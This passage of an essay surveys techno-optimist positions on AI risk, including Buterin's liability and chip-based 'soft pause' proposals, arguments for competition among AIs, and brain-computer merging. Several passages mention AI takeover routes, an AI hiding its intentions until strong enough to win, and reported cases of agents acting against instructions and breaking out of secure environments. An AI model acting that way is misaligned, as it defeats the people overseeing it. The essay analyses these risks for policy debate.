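Bostrom had proposed much of this in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He argued that people probably cannot prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, but can affect when it arrives and what arrives before it. His proposal, which he called differential technological development, was to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the dangers of the others. For instance, researchers might speed up work on vaccines and sensors while holding back work on biological weapons.

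This allowed a transhumanist to accept the argument that a dangerous machine was bound to come without giving up on safety, because it would still matter whether the protection against it came first.

Buterin added that protection should not depend on a trusted authority. But in his 2023 essay he offered much less on the other half of Bostrom's proposal, slowing down dangerous technologies. In 2025 he conceded that he had made only "vague appeals to not build risky forms of superintelligence".

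### If AI arrives before the defences

AI safety researchers noticed the omission, and Buterin called their criticism the most compelling he had received. They argued that people could build all the air filters and secure software they needed if they had fifty years to prepare, but that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three years after that. In that case, speeding up good technologies would not be enough, and someone would have to slow down the bad ones through laws that powerful people would dislike.

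Buterin considered which regulations he would support if the risk was high and superintelligence was perhaps five years away. He wanted rules that would not go out of date as quickly as SB-1047's threshold, which was based on the cost of training a model. Developers were already shifting their spending from training models to running them, and the threshold would not count the cost of running them.

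Buterin's first choice was legal liability, since a court can award damages whatever technology caused the harm. He would start with users because they decide what an AI does, and he expects them to want "mecha suits for the human mind" (mecha are the giant robots that people pilot in Japanese cartoons) rather than "self-sustaining intelligent life". He also worries that companies facing liability would protect themselves by keeping models secret and spying on their customers, a risk he thinks is lower when users are liable.

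Buterin thinks users' inability to pay for a catastrophe is a smaller problem than it looks, because an AI company's average customer has money and would demand a product that is safe to use. He would still extend liability to deployers, who run a model as a service, and to developers, who build it. Developers who publish a model for anyone to download have little control over it afterwards, so his rough principle is that people may build things they don't control, but those who keep control must use some of it, perhaps a fifth, for public purposes.

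Buterin's idea of making the owners of hacked equipment liable would give everyone with a computer network or a biology laboratory a reason to secure it, including people who have nothing to do with AI. It is the closest link between his regulations and the rest of d/acc. However, it would also punish victims of a crime, such as a hospital whose equipment was hacked.

Liability is limited because courts award damages after the harm, and no courts would remain after an extinction. It can prevent extinction only if the fear of paying for smaller disasters makes people careful enough. It also does little to restrain armies, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a catastrophe.

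### The soft pause

Buterin would save the soft pause, a temporary cut of 90–99% in the world's computing power, for a critical moment. He thinks a year in "wartime mode" could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency. Governments could prepare by requiring owners to register their AI hardware and prove where it is. He also describes a more elaborate method that uses digital signatures, which are codes that only their owner can produce but anyone can check.

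1. Manufacturers build a trusted chip into industrial AI hardware, and leave consumer devices alone.
2. Each week, three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties, issue their signatures.
3. The chip checks for all three signatures, and if they are valid, it lets the hardware run for another week.
4. In an emergency, the bodies stop signing, and the hardware stops when its last approval expires.

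The signatures would not name any particular device, so the same three would work for every machine in the world. Nobody could keep one country's machines running without doing the same for its rivals. The chip could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that anyone can inspect. That would make it hard for the three bodies to secretly give their signatures to a favoured army.

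Buterin lists several advantages of the scheme. Developers would lose almost nothing until an emergency came. Having to connect to the internet every week is annoying enough that people would resist extending the scheme to laptops. Inspectors could check hardware at random. AI depends so heavily on computing power that cutting it by a factor of ten to a hundred might decide whether people could still defeat a system that had escaped their control.

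The design also has drawbacks. It would affect only hardware that contained the chip, so governments would have to require it years before they needed it. Because the hardware needs all three signatures, any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's advanced computing, by mistake or under pressure from a government. Buterin worries most that nobody will be able to stop AI in time, so he may consider that risk acceptable. Governments might also fail to agree on such controls or to enforce them.

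Buterin does not claim that liability or the soft pause would work for long. He estimates that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. The two measures would allow time to build the defences. An AI might take over by hacking computers, releasing a plague or persuading people to trust it and distrust one another, and three of his four domains are meant to prevent this.

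### Whether Buterin still opposes restriction

Buterin is hard to describe as an opponent of restriction, because he has worked out how to switch off most of the world's AI hardware. Even an off switch that was never used would be a restriction, since manufacturers would have to install it.

Buterin objects to slowing AI before there is an emergency. When the American senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to data centre construction in December 2025, Buterin replied that policymakers and engineers should work on an emergency "pause button" instead, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*. That preference makes sense if people will recognise the emergency when it comes. Buterin expects warning signs, such as a nearly superintelligent system starting to act in ways that risk catastrophic damage. But if a system hid its intentions until it was strong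 enough to win, or if the three bodies spent a month arguing about what they had seen, the button would be much less useful than a slowdown that had already begun.

Buterin also objects to restrictions that apply only to some people. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then more or less force China to accept limits on its hardware. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of central control, and would rather "limit everyone on an equal footing". This separates him from accelerationists who reject limits in general, and from many supporters of limits who expect their own side to enforce them.

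### Nielsen's criticisms

Nielsen admired the 2023 essay, which he thought handled the tensions between speed, safety and fairness better than either e/acc or AI doomerism. But his first doubt about whether d/acc could work was about money. Safety is a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they pay for it, so companies tend to supply too little. Nielsen estimated that the makers of Covid vaccines kept almost none of the value they created, and thought the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much. Buterin had said that pursuing profit would not by itself lead in the right direction, but he had not explained how to change what was profitable.

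Buterin partly answers this in his 2025 essay. He admits that private companies own most leading projects in areas such as vaccines, and that minimising central control ruins many ordinary business models. He proposes new ways of funding open projects. In the latest, called deep funding, human jurors compare two projects at a time and judge which contributed more to some result. AI models then estimate the remaining comparisons, and the system relies most on the models that agree best with the jurors. Deep funding might help spend a budget wisely, but someone still has to provide the money. Nielsen had suggested a tax on harms done by AI, which would work much like a carbon price, but both require a government.

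Nielsen also doubted that spreading technology spreads power. In principle he could rewrite his open-source web browser, but in practice he is "stuck with what I'm given", because very few people have the skill and time. A superintelligent assistant could do the rewriting, though he suspected that most people would struggle to specify what they wanted. AI has since become far better at writing software, which weakens his point about skill and time more than his point about specifying what to build.

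Nielsen's most serious doubt was about "recipes for ruin", his term for technologies that could threaten civilisation and would be trivial to make once someone knew how. He thought d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist. If they do, faster research will eventually find one, and air filters and secure computers won't reliably protect people from everyone who has read it. The only sensible policy he could see in that case was to remain ignorant. This leads back to Joy's proposal to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, which the optimists of 2000 had called impossible.

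Nielsen was also less pessimistic than Buterin about restraint. He pointed to asbestos, the pesticide DDT and the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and concluded that people are "quite good at deciding to give up dangerous technologies", even very profitable ones. None of these offered anything like the power of superintelligence, but they are a reason to doubt that restraint always fails when a technology is profitable.

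By 2026 Nielsen's thinking had moved closer to d/acc in one respect. The blog post *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* (nescio13, 2026) quotes an essay from that February in which he compares AI with fire. He wrote that societies made fire safe through building materials, surveillance and institutions, rather than by "putting guardrails on matches". Buterin's proposal to hold the owners of hacked equipment liable follows the same logic. But fire codes are compulsory, expensive and, as Nielsen says, unpopular, and a society that avoids restricting AI itself may have to impose similar rules on everything around it.

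### What Buterin has said in 2026

Buterin now says more openly that he wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly anything a person can, to arrive more slowly. In March 2026 he debated Verdon on a podcast, which Andreessen's venture-capital firm later republished as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). According to Coinlive, he said he was not against AGI but that it would be safer in eight years than in four. He also complained that some people were creating advanced technology while others in the same city were homeless.

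Buterin still campaigns for AI that stays close to its users. When a developer announced an autonomous AI agent in February, he replied "Bro, this is wrong", according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026). He objected to lengthening the "feedback distance" between people and AI, meaning letting machines act for longer without human correction. He hopes that keeping AI close to people will eventually lead the two to merge. In a May interview, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (2026), he discussed "sanctuary technology", which provides safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom.

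His most recent essay, from 28 November, attacks a plan that some people in AI safety favour. The blogger Scott Alexander had criticised the idea that AI workers who think their employers are reckless should resign and warn the public. Alexander still supports a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. But he also wants to keep open what he calls Plan C, in which companies that care about safety would build as large a lead as possible, pause together just before AI became truly dangerous, use their lead to make it safe, and release it just before less careful companies caught up.

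Buterin considers this a more thoughtful version of the plan held by nationalists who want America to win the race. In both, the good people must hurry to build the dangerous thing before the bad people do. He argues against it using one of Alexander's older essays, which praised "asymmetric weapons", such as logical debate, that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Racing to superintelligence works equally well for anyone who believes in their own goodness, and nearly everyone does. The defensive technologies in d/acc are supposed to be asymmetric weapons, because they keep people safe without anyone having to establish who the good people are.

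He also thinks Plan C would fail by its own standards if several companies tried it. Each might see the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), and the careful companies would end up racing one another. He suggests a "transparent sandbox" that would store parts of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) in different countries, so that no single organisation held the whole model. Like the three signatures, this would make it harder for anyone to act alone.

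He also sympathises with companies in China and elsewhere that publish their models' weights for anyone to download. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he argues that open models reduce the advantage of closed laboratories and give more people access to defensive tools. This is hard to reconcile with his emergency brake, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and the soft pause would deliberately exempt their laptops. In 2025, however, he expected the most powerful models to stay closed. If they don't, defenders have about five years, by his own estimate, to prepare for each new model that its developers publish.

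Buterin claims only "medium confidence" in these views, and he does not think spreading AI widely would be enough to keep it under control. In 2023, he doubted that a world with many superintelligent systems would stay balanced for long, because he had struggled to stop any one group from dominating Ethereum. Other techno-optimists are much more confident that it would.

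## The case that competition is the best safeguard

Marc Andreessen and Guillaume Verdon do not share Buterin's doubts about balance. They think competition is the best protection against dangerous AI, and that putting anybody in charge of AI is more dangerous than leaving it alone. People who praise competition in AI make two largely unrelated arguments. One is that China will build dangerous AI if the United States holds back, so the United States is safer going fast. The other is that many AI systems in many hands will check one another, so the danger is a single power with no equals.

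### Rival countries

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk and wanted the West to win the race outright. Four months later, he wrote in his manifesto that technologically weak democracies "lose to their autocratic rivals, making everyone worse off". By July 2024, he and Ben Horowitz, his venture-capital partner, had made this a political cause. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) ranked American technological supremacy among the most important political issues and called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups.

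On a podcast the same month, Horowitz praised Donald Trump for telling the two men that AI was "very scary, but we absolutely have to win" (Masnick and Bode quote the podcast at length on the website Techdirt). He preferred this to the Biden administration's efforts to anticipate problems, which he compared to outlawing cars because somebody might one day build an uncontrollable one that does 500 miles an hour. Horowitz would wait until a danger appeared and then regulate it. That works for cars because a crash kills a few people and everyone else learns from it, but it would not work for a superintelligence that killed everyone the first time it went wrong.

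The investor David Sacks, who was Trump's "AI czar" and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said in June 2026 that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China in AI and could lose that lead by overregulating (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

A month later, Sacks defended American companies that build on Chinese models. His examples in *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) were the startups Thinking Machines and Cursor, which both built on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download. He argued that once developers run such a model on their own computers, no data goes back to China and the model is no longer really Chinese. This is reasonable, but if each country can download the other's published models, a lead of a few months is worth less than Sacks suggests.

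By September he thought worry about AI was "becoming a panic", as he told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), but he doesn't oppose every restriction. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would let AI companies slow down if they chose to, and would rely on product liability to discipline them instead of having the government approve their models. These views put him on the lowest rung of the ladder.

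The rival-country argument holds only if China will go ahead whatever the United States does, and if the world will be safer if the United States gets there first. Who wins matters a great deal if the fear is that a dictatorship will use AI to dominate everyone else, but much less if the fear is misalignment, because a superintelligence that escapes its makers is about as dangerous whether they work in California or Hangzhou.

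Supporters can reply that American companies would take more care. They may be right, but taking care requires time, and the purpose of the lead is to provide it. On Sacks's figures, the United States could hold each finished model back for some weeks of testing without losing its lead, especially if developers kept training the next one in the meantime. It would lose that lead if it paused alone for a year. The argument is therefore a serious objection to one country adopting the stricter measures alone, but a weak objection to testing and liability.

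The argument also assumes that China wouldn't agree to slow down too. Chris Hyams, who used to run the job site Indeed, wrote *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) shortly before Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026. He wants the American and Chinese governments to treat safety as a shared priority, and he lists recent cases of AI agents acting against instructions, breaking out of supposedly secure environments and hacking companies. China's government has as much reason as America's to dislike this behavior.

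Verdon thinks a deal would fail anyway. In *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview from July 2026 with the physicist Steve Hsu and two documentary makers, he predicted that even if China and the United States agreed to pause, "secretly they wouldn't pause". He dislikes comparisons with nuclear weapons because a bomb is useful only for destruction, whereas AI is useful for almost everything, so cheating is more tempting. He is probably right about the temptation, but whether countries would give in to it depends on how likely they were to get caught, which he didn't discuss.

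### Many AIs in many hands

Andreessen reaches the balance-among-AIs argument through economics. His essay borrows an old story about Prohibition, the United States' ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society, and bootleggers supported it because they profited from selling alcohol illegally. Andreessen thinks that AI regulation also has its Baptists, who sincerely fear extinction, and its bootleggers, the chief executives who would profit from rules that kept out startups and open-source software. He expects the bootleggers to win. After the 2008 financial crisis, he points out, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and those same banks are now much larger.

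His remedy, as Fortune (2023) reported, is to let AI companies build as fast as they like but deny them rules that protect them from competitors. The example of the banks is a fair warning, but lawmakers can write rules that apply only to the most expensive models, as California's did in SB-1047. Even without regulation, the cost of training keeps most startups from building the most advanced models, which counts against the manifesto's claim that "markets prevent monopolies and cartels".

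Verdon is more worried about domination than about high prices. He told Hsu that "the greatest danger is actually a huge gap in capabilities" between one company or country and the rest. Whoever has much better AI can predict what everyone else will do, and so manipulate or control them. He sees central regulation as a way of creating this gap on purpose.

Hsu argued that any restriction on AI would have to cover the whole world, because if Singapore kept building AI while every other country restricted it, Singapore would win. He said this would take a world government, and whoever ran one with its own superintelligence could rule everyone else. Verdon said he would rather die than let such a government use its AI to "engineer consent for anything" and leave elections with little meaning.

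He thinks Dario Amodei is a good person, but that concentrated power attracts dishonest people, one of whom might push Amodei aside. He compares a centralised system to a network with one controlling node, where an attacker who corrupts that node controls everything. If there are many separate nodes, a new one can replace any that is lost. He therefore wants people to support open-source AI, join smaller laboratories, and own an AI that runs on their own computer. He calls this a "Second Amendment" for computing power, after the American right to bear arms. The idea was also the theme of an earlier interview, Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024).

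In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to turn off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Verdon told Hsu that the problem would not have arisen if OpenAI and Musk's company xAI had owned equally strong models. But within weeks the government also made OpenAI limit the release of GPT 5.6, as Masnick and Bode report. A second strong company was little protection because both answered to the same government. The episode is better evidence for downloadable models, which no government can switch off, though this also means that nobody can switch them off if they turn out to be dangerous.

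He also blames Anthropic for trying to build a "singleton", a single AI with no rivals, "even though that's not what the market wants". But Anthropic is a private company that found its investors and customers in that market. If competition can produce the singleton he fears, something besides competition is needed to prevent it.

The two arguments for competition also conflict with each other. A country that wants to win a race has a strong reason to bring its best laboratories under state control, which is what Verdon fears. He thinks each country would end up with its own all-powerful AI and that the rivalry between them could lead to "some pretty big wars". Andreessen wants American supremacy, which means a huge gap in capabilities in America's favor. He could argue that a democracy is the safest owner of such a lead. Verdon would have trouble agreeing, since he told Hsu that governments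 were the last people he wanted in charge of AI.

Even a stable balance protects only those who are part of it. In the nineteenth century the European powers kept one another in check fairly well, but they still divided Africa among themselves. People would benefit from a balance among AIs only if they had AIs of their own that reliably did what they wanted. When Verdon describes people's personal AIs as "an extension of themselves", he assumes that someone has already solved misalignment. If nobody has, spreading AI widely gives everyone a system with aims of its own.

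### Why AIs might obey a law

In a 2023 *Wired* essay, *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, the physicist and science-fiction writer David Brin tried to explain what would make AIs check one another and leave people alone. He thinks societies have restrained powerful people mainly by setting other powerful people against them, as when one lawyer takes on another. Ordinary people may be unable to follow what a superintelligent system is doing, but a rival system could follow it and report it if rewarded.

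For this to work, each AI has to be a separate individual that others can identify. Brin would give every AI a registered identity tied to a particular piece of hardware, and people and companies would refuse to deal with any AI without one. An AI with an identity can build up a reputation and lose it, while one that can copy itself under new names loses little by getting caught. Somebody would have to run the register and make sure that people use it, which is more organisation than Verdon usually likes.

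In a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should worry less about AIs' values than about whether AIs settle disputes peacefully. People can buy bread without sharing the shopkeeper's values. While AIs are roughly as capable as people, both sides gain from trade and from a law they both accept. Once AIs are far more capable, Hanson thinks people will be like retirees choosing a country. They will have little work to offer, so they will need a place that respects their savings. He hopes that AIs will keep respecting human property if they use the same law to protect their own.

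Hanson's argument depends on there being many AIs, because a single AI would have no equals to keep the peace with and so would not need law for that purpose. Since a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he has doubted that one AI would suddenly leap far ahead of all the others.

The comparison with retirees is helpful, but retirees vote, have children in the working population and belong to a group that everyone hopes to join. AIs would have none of those ties to people. Many powerful groups have also kept the law among their own members while breaking it with outsiders. American settlers enforced contracts with one another in court while their government broke treaties with Native American nations. AIs could do the same if they could tell human property from their own and lost nothing by taking it.

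### What the physics leaves out

Verdon gave Hsu a fuller version of e/acc's argument that life, intelligence and markets spread by capturing free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. He added that a creature that can predict its surroundings finds more free energy and avoids more nasty surprises.

He therefore measures progress by the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. He prefers this to measuring pleasure and suffering, as he says effective altruists do. In his view, pain is only a rough signal that someone may be about to die, so it makes more sense to measure how well a thing survives.

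If all of this is right, a society that uses more energy and intelligence will probably outgrow one that uses less, which is roughly what Verdon means by "accelerate or die". But this doesn't mean people will be part of that society. The scale measures power, so a solar system run entirely by machines gets the same score as one full of people if both use the same amount. Hsu, who likes the idea, imagined that aliens who found a civilisation capturing half the energy of its sun would be impressed whatever sort of brain had done it.

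The physics may even count against people. Verdon said that humans who stay as they are will "progressively become low fitness and die out". He noted that the brain runs on about 20 watts and guessed that a model like Mythos needs around a megawatt, so biology still has an advantage. But his company, Extropic, is developing chips that he hopes will provide 10,000 times as much intelligence per watt, which would cut that megawatt to 100 watts.

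Verdon also borrows from the biologist Ronald Fisher, who showed that a population adapts faster when its members vary more. He wants civilisation to try as many things as possible, and compares caution to keeping money out of the stock market, which keeps it safe but stops it from growing. Hsu suggested that people who fear AI would accept any amount of variety as long as the chance of disaster for humanity stayed very low. Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade", because the great inventions are as extreme and as hard to predict as the disasters.

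But investors do make that trade, by never putting all their money into one company. Evolution and venture capital can both tolerate a lot of failure because one species or startup can usually die without taking the others with it. A superintelligence that escaped control might be a failure for everyone at once. Fisher's result doesn't support a gamble that could wipe out the whole population.

### Which dangers they accept

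Both men accept more of the danger than their slogans suggest, but they accept different parts of it.

| Danger | Andreessen | Verdon |
|---|---|---|
| AI turns on people by itself | Dismisses it as "a profound category error" | Says AI has "little to no interest in self-persistence" today, but that people could build AI that does |
| Criminals, terrorists or hostile states misuse AI | Accepts it as "the one I actually agree with" | Accepts it, and expects better AI to provide the defence |
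| One company or country gets far ahead | Fears a Chinese lead, or a cartel at home | Calls it "the greatest danger" |
| Machines replace people | Denies it: "All the machines work for us" | Expects some purely artificial life, and is "at peace" with it |

Of the five risks Andreessen considers in his essay, he grants only misuse. In the passage that Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023) reproduces, he says there is "no question" that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He rejects a ban with the familiar argument that nobody can stop AI, because it is made of mathematics and code, which are much easier to come by than plutonium. He does not grant that misuse could cause a catastrophe.

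Andreessen dismisses misalignment because AI "doesn't have goals", since it isn't alive. The writer Alan Jacobs, in margin notes on the essay, points out that Andreessen also promises every child an "infinitely compassionate" AI tutor. Andreessen seems to credit AI with human qualities only when they are attractive, and otherwise to treat it as mere code. A chess program isn't alive either, yet it plays to win. In 2023 Andreessen asked, reasonably, what evidence could test the fear of rogue AI. The incidents Hyams lists are some of that evidence. They show that AI can act against its instructions without being alive, though not that it will kill everyone.

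Verdon's dismissal is more conditional. He compares today's AI to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and lives by his notes. It starts up, does some work and shuts down, so it has no reason to protect itself. He admits that this could change, and says in the same interview that AIs are starting to persist. If they came to value their own survival, he thinks that people who talk of bombing data centres would provoke a war with them. He calls this "hyperstition", a belief that helps bring about what it describes. His example is researchers who study dangerous viruses and accidentally release one, which supports being careful with dangerous research rather than doing all research faster.

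It is also hard to know how literally to take Verdon. He told Hsu that he created Beff Jezos as an "instrumental character" and deliberately took the opposite extreme from the AI safety movement, because moderate posts get fewer readers. He used to favour "pure decentralization" and now thinks some balance is necessary. He can imagine a little regulation, something like a central bank setting a single interest rate. But he thinks "no regulation is best" until people understand how the technology works. Many of his opponents would say that this lack of understanding is the reason to slow down.

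### The charge of self-interest

Andreessen has an obvious financial interest in AI, which was already central to many of the startups he invested in by 2023, as Fortune noted. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected over 10,000 tweets and found Andreessen's firm among the accounts behind a wave of attacks on AI safety advocates that September. The firm also funds some of the political groups that joined in, though other critics had no known links to the industry. Verdon sells AI hardware and admits to being biased. On the other side, Johnston describes many safety groups as well funded, and Hyams sits on the board of a political fund that supports limits on AI. A financial interest is a good reason to distrust someone's unsupported forecasts and to check their facts, but it doesn't show whether rival AIs would restrain one another. Not all investors agree with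 Andreessen, either. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, published by the venture-capital firm Point Nine, accuses him of psychoanalysing people who worry about AI instead of answering them. In his own essay, Andreessen concedes that it isn't enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives", but then describes AI safety experts as "paid to be doomers".

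## Merging with AI, or accepting it as a successor

Verdon loosely calls a personal AI an extension of its owner, but other techno-optimists want to join human brains to AI until the two form one mind. They argue that if people become part of the superintelligence, there will be no separate AI to turn against them. Max More wanted something like this in 2000, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, have since founded companies that work towards it.

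The argument for merging with AI is more pessimistic than it sounds, because it assumes that people as they are now could not control a superintelligence. A few thinkers go further and would accept AI as humanity's successor without any merger. They don't think it would be a tragedy if AI took over.

### Kurzweil's timetable

Kurzweil's timeline for merging with AI is the best known. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he expects AI to pass human level by 2029. He thinks that in the late 2030s, robots the size of red blood cells will enter the brain through its capillaries and connect its top layer to extra digital neurons in the cloud, much as a phone connects to a data centre. He expects this to have expanded human intelligence a millionfold by 2045, an event he calls the Singularity.

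Kurzweil's confidence comes largely from the falling price of computing. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he calculated that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had in 2005. In 2010 he rated his own forecasts 86% accurate, though *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that some independent estimates are much lower. His 2029 date for human-level AI looks more plausible now than it did when Stanford University held a conference about it. By Kurzweil's account, 80% of the experts there thought human-level AI would take at least a century.

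Cheaper computing doesn't solve the problem of getting a robot through a capillary to the right neuron, and nobody has built a robot that can do it. In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a startup that wants people to inhale magnetically controlled nanoparticles through the nose. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that the company was still experimenting on mice and that the headset it showed guests was a non-working mock-up.

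Kurzweil doesn't claim that merging will make AI safe by itself. In his 2024 book, he warns that if people fail to meet the challenges of these technologies, "our very survival is in question", as quoted in The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*. In an extract from the book, he concedes that people won't fully understand most of a superintelligence's decisions, even if it explains them. He compares this to a Go program so strong that the best human player couldn't entirely follow its reasoning. He puts some hope in research on getting AI systems to reveal everything relevant they know, and some in the market, because each step towards superintelligence has to win customers. He also expects AI to reflect human values because it grows out of the human economy.

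In a March 2025 interview in Barcelona, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil was asked whether people might lose control of AI. He replied that earlier worries had been overcome and that powerful new methods for solving problems keep appearing. He had already mentioned that language models make up facts less often than they used to. That is true, but making fewer mistakes makes a system more capable, and people are afraid of capable systems with the wrong aims.

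### Musk, Altman and Buterin

Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to build brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands for a machine. In 2020 he summed up its mission as "If you can't beat em, join em". His argument is about bandwidth, the amount of information a channel can carry each second. People take in a lot through their eyes but send out very little, mostly by speaking or tapping a screen with two thumbs. An AI can exchange data billions of times faster. Musk has said that even a friendly AI would find talking to people like talking to a tree, and he thinks a faster connection would keep human wishes relevant.

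Musk bases his picture of the merged mind on how the brain already works. The cortex, the outer part of the brain that does most of its clever thinking, spends much of its effort meeting the demands of the older limbic system, which handles fear, hunger and desire. Musk hopes AI could become a third layer, far cleverer than the other two but still serving them.

Altman made a different argument in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*. He wrote that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so a merger was probably humanity's "best-case scenario". He feared that people would otherwise be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing more to do. He thought merging could mean putting electrodes in the brain or just becoming very close friends with a chatbot, and that it had already begun, because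 phones and social media were steering what people did and felt.

The broad version is easy to believe, but the safety argument doesn't apply to it, because even a close friend is a separate party who can betray you. Altman later backed the narrow version too, as a co-founder of Merge Labs, which launched in January 2026 with about $250 million from OpenAI and other investors. The company hopes to reach neurons with ultrasound and specially designed molecules instead of electrodes.

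Buterin reached the same conclusion in his 2023 essay, but proposed a more gradual path. He assumed that unless a world government could watch everyone with a laptop, somebody would eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people. He thought no group of humans using tools with their hands could compete with it. He therefore proposed starting with AI tools that ask for human input at each stage, then moving to brain interfaces, which could cut the delay between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Next would come biological improvements to the brain, and perhaps eventually uploading, or copying a mind onto a computer. He admitted that the later stages "get weird", but noted that an uploaded person could survive an attack by keeping a backup.

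Buterin's reason for the early steps is the most practical of the three. He argues that if a person takes part in each decision, developers have less need to build an AI that makes long-range plans by itself, so they are less likely to build one whose plans are bad.

### How far brain implants have got

Surgeons gave Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, the first Neuralink implant in January 2024. They removed a circle of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the part of his brain that controls movement. He can now move a cursor by thinking about it. Vance's article *The Merge*, which shares its title with Altman's post, calls him the closest thing we have to a cyborg. Only 10–15% of the electrodes in Arbaugh's implant were working by August 2024, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*.

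Researchers usually measure these devices in bits per second. For cursor control, the figure reflects how quickly and accurately the user selects targets on a screen.

| Who or what | Bits per second | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three volunteers in a 2017 Stanford study | 3.7 | Choosing targets, through an implant with an external cable |
| Able-bodied people | 8–10 | Choosing targets with a mouse |
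| Best Neuralink participant, reported in October 2026 | 11.32 | Choosing targets, through a wireless implant |
| Paradromics, a rival company | Over 200 | Identifying sounds from recordings of a sheep's brain |

The range for able-bodied people comes from Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and the Neuralink record comes from Antipov's *Рекорд мозга* (2026). Laboratories use different tasks and scoring methods, so the comparison is rough. The last row, from Paradromics' *Think Fast*, is the least comparable because it shows how much information a device can pick up about what an animal is hearing. Nobody has yet shown that a person can deliberately send 200 bits a second.

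These implants greatly help the people who use them. A man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, has spoken through a University of California, Davis implant with 99% accuracy over two years of daily use and works full time (Constantin, 2026, *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*). In September 2026, Paradromics announced that its first participant had talked to her grandchildren by phone.

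Brain implants are far behind as a defence against superintelligence. Neuralink's record is about three times the Stanford figure from 2017, or one doubling every six years. By Kurzweil's own figure, computing power per dollar has doubled about every 17 months. AI is also improving faster than its hardware. METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had been up to October 2025.

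Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November, when the US Food and Drug Administration allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the large study that comes before a request for approval. Dent reported the decision in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026), and Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still experimental. In June, a competitor, Synchron, was preparing its own pivotal trial of a device threaded through a blood vessel, according to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026). Both companies are trying to help patients who can't move. Trials in healthy people who want to be smarter would have to meet a much higher standard, because healthy volunteers have more to lose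 from brain surgery.

Less invasive devices might avoid that problem. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) argues that such devices are necessary because even 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, while thoughts are spread all over it. Aleph uses ultrasound to map blood flow, which rises where neurons are firing. It has produced a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living brain through an intact skull, but this is still far from a two-way link. Constantin's *The pieces are finally in place* (2026) reports that another ultrasound company, Bridge Neurotech, raised $13.5 million in October. That is a tiny fraction of what companies spend on AI.

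An optimist can answer that AI will speed up the work, and it has already begun to. Signals from individual neurons drift over time, so decoders (the programs that interpret them) need regular adjustment. Antipov writes that Neuralink trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of brain recordings, which let some users calibrate for ten minutes a week instead of ten minutes a day. But no amount of computing removes the need to implant a device in people and wait to see whether it harms them. A superintelligence might find a way around even that, but people would then be letting it design hardware for their brains, and they would need to know beforehand that they could trust it.

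Kurzweil expects AI to pass human level by 2029 and brains to connect to the cloud in the late 2030s. If he is right, people will live alongside smarter machines for most of a decade before they can merge with them, and merging can't protect anyone during those years. Someone who thought merging was humanity's best defence would therefore want AI to slow down until the interfaces were ready. Altman came close to this position when he called for worldwide coordination in his essay, and Buterin now holds roughly this view.

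### Who would decide in a merged mind

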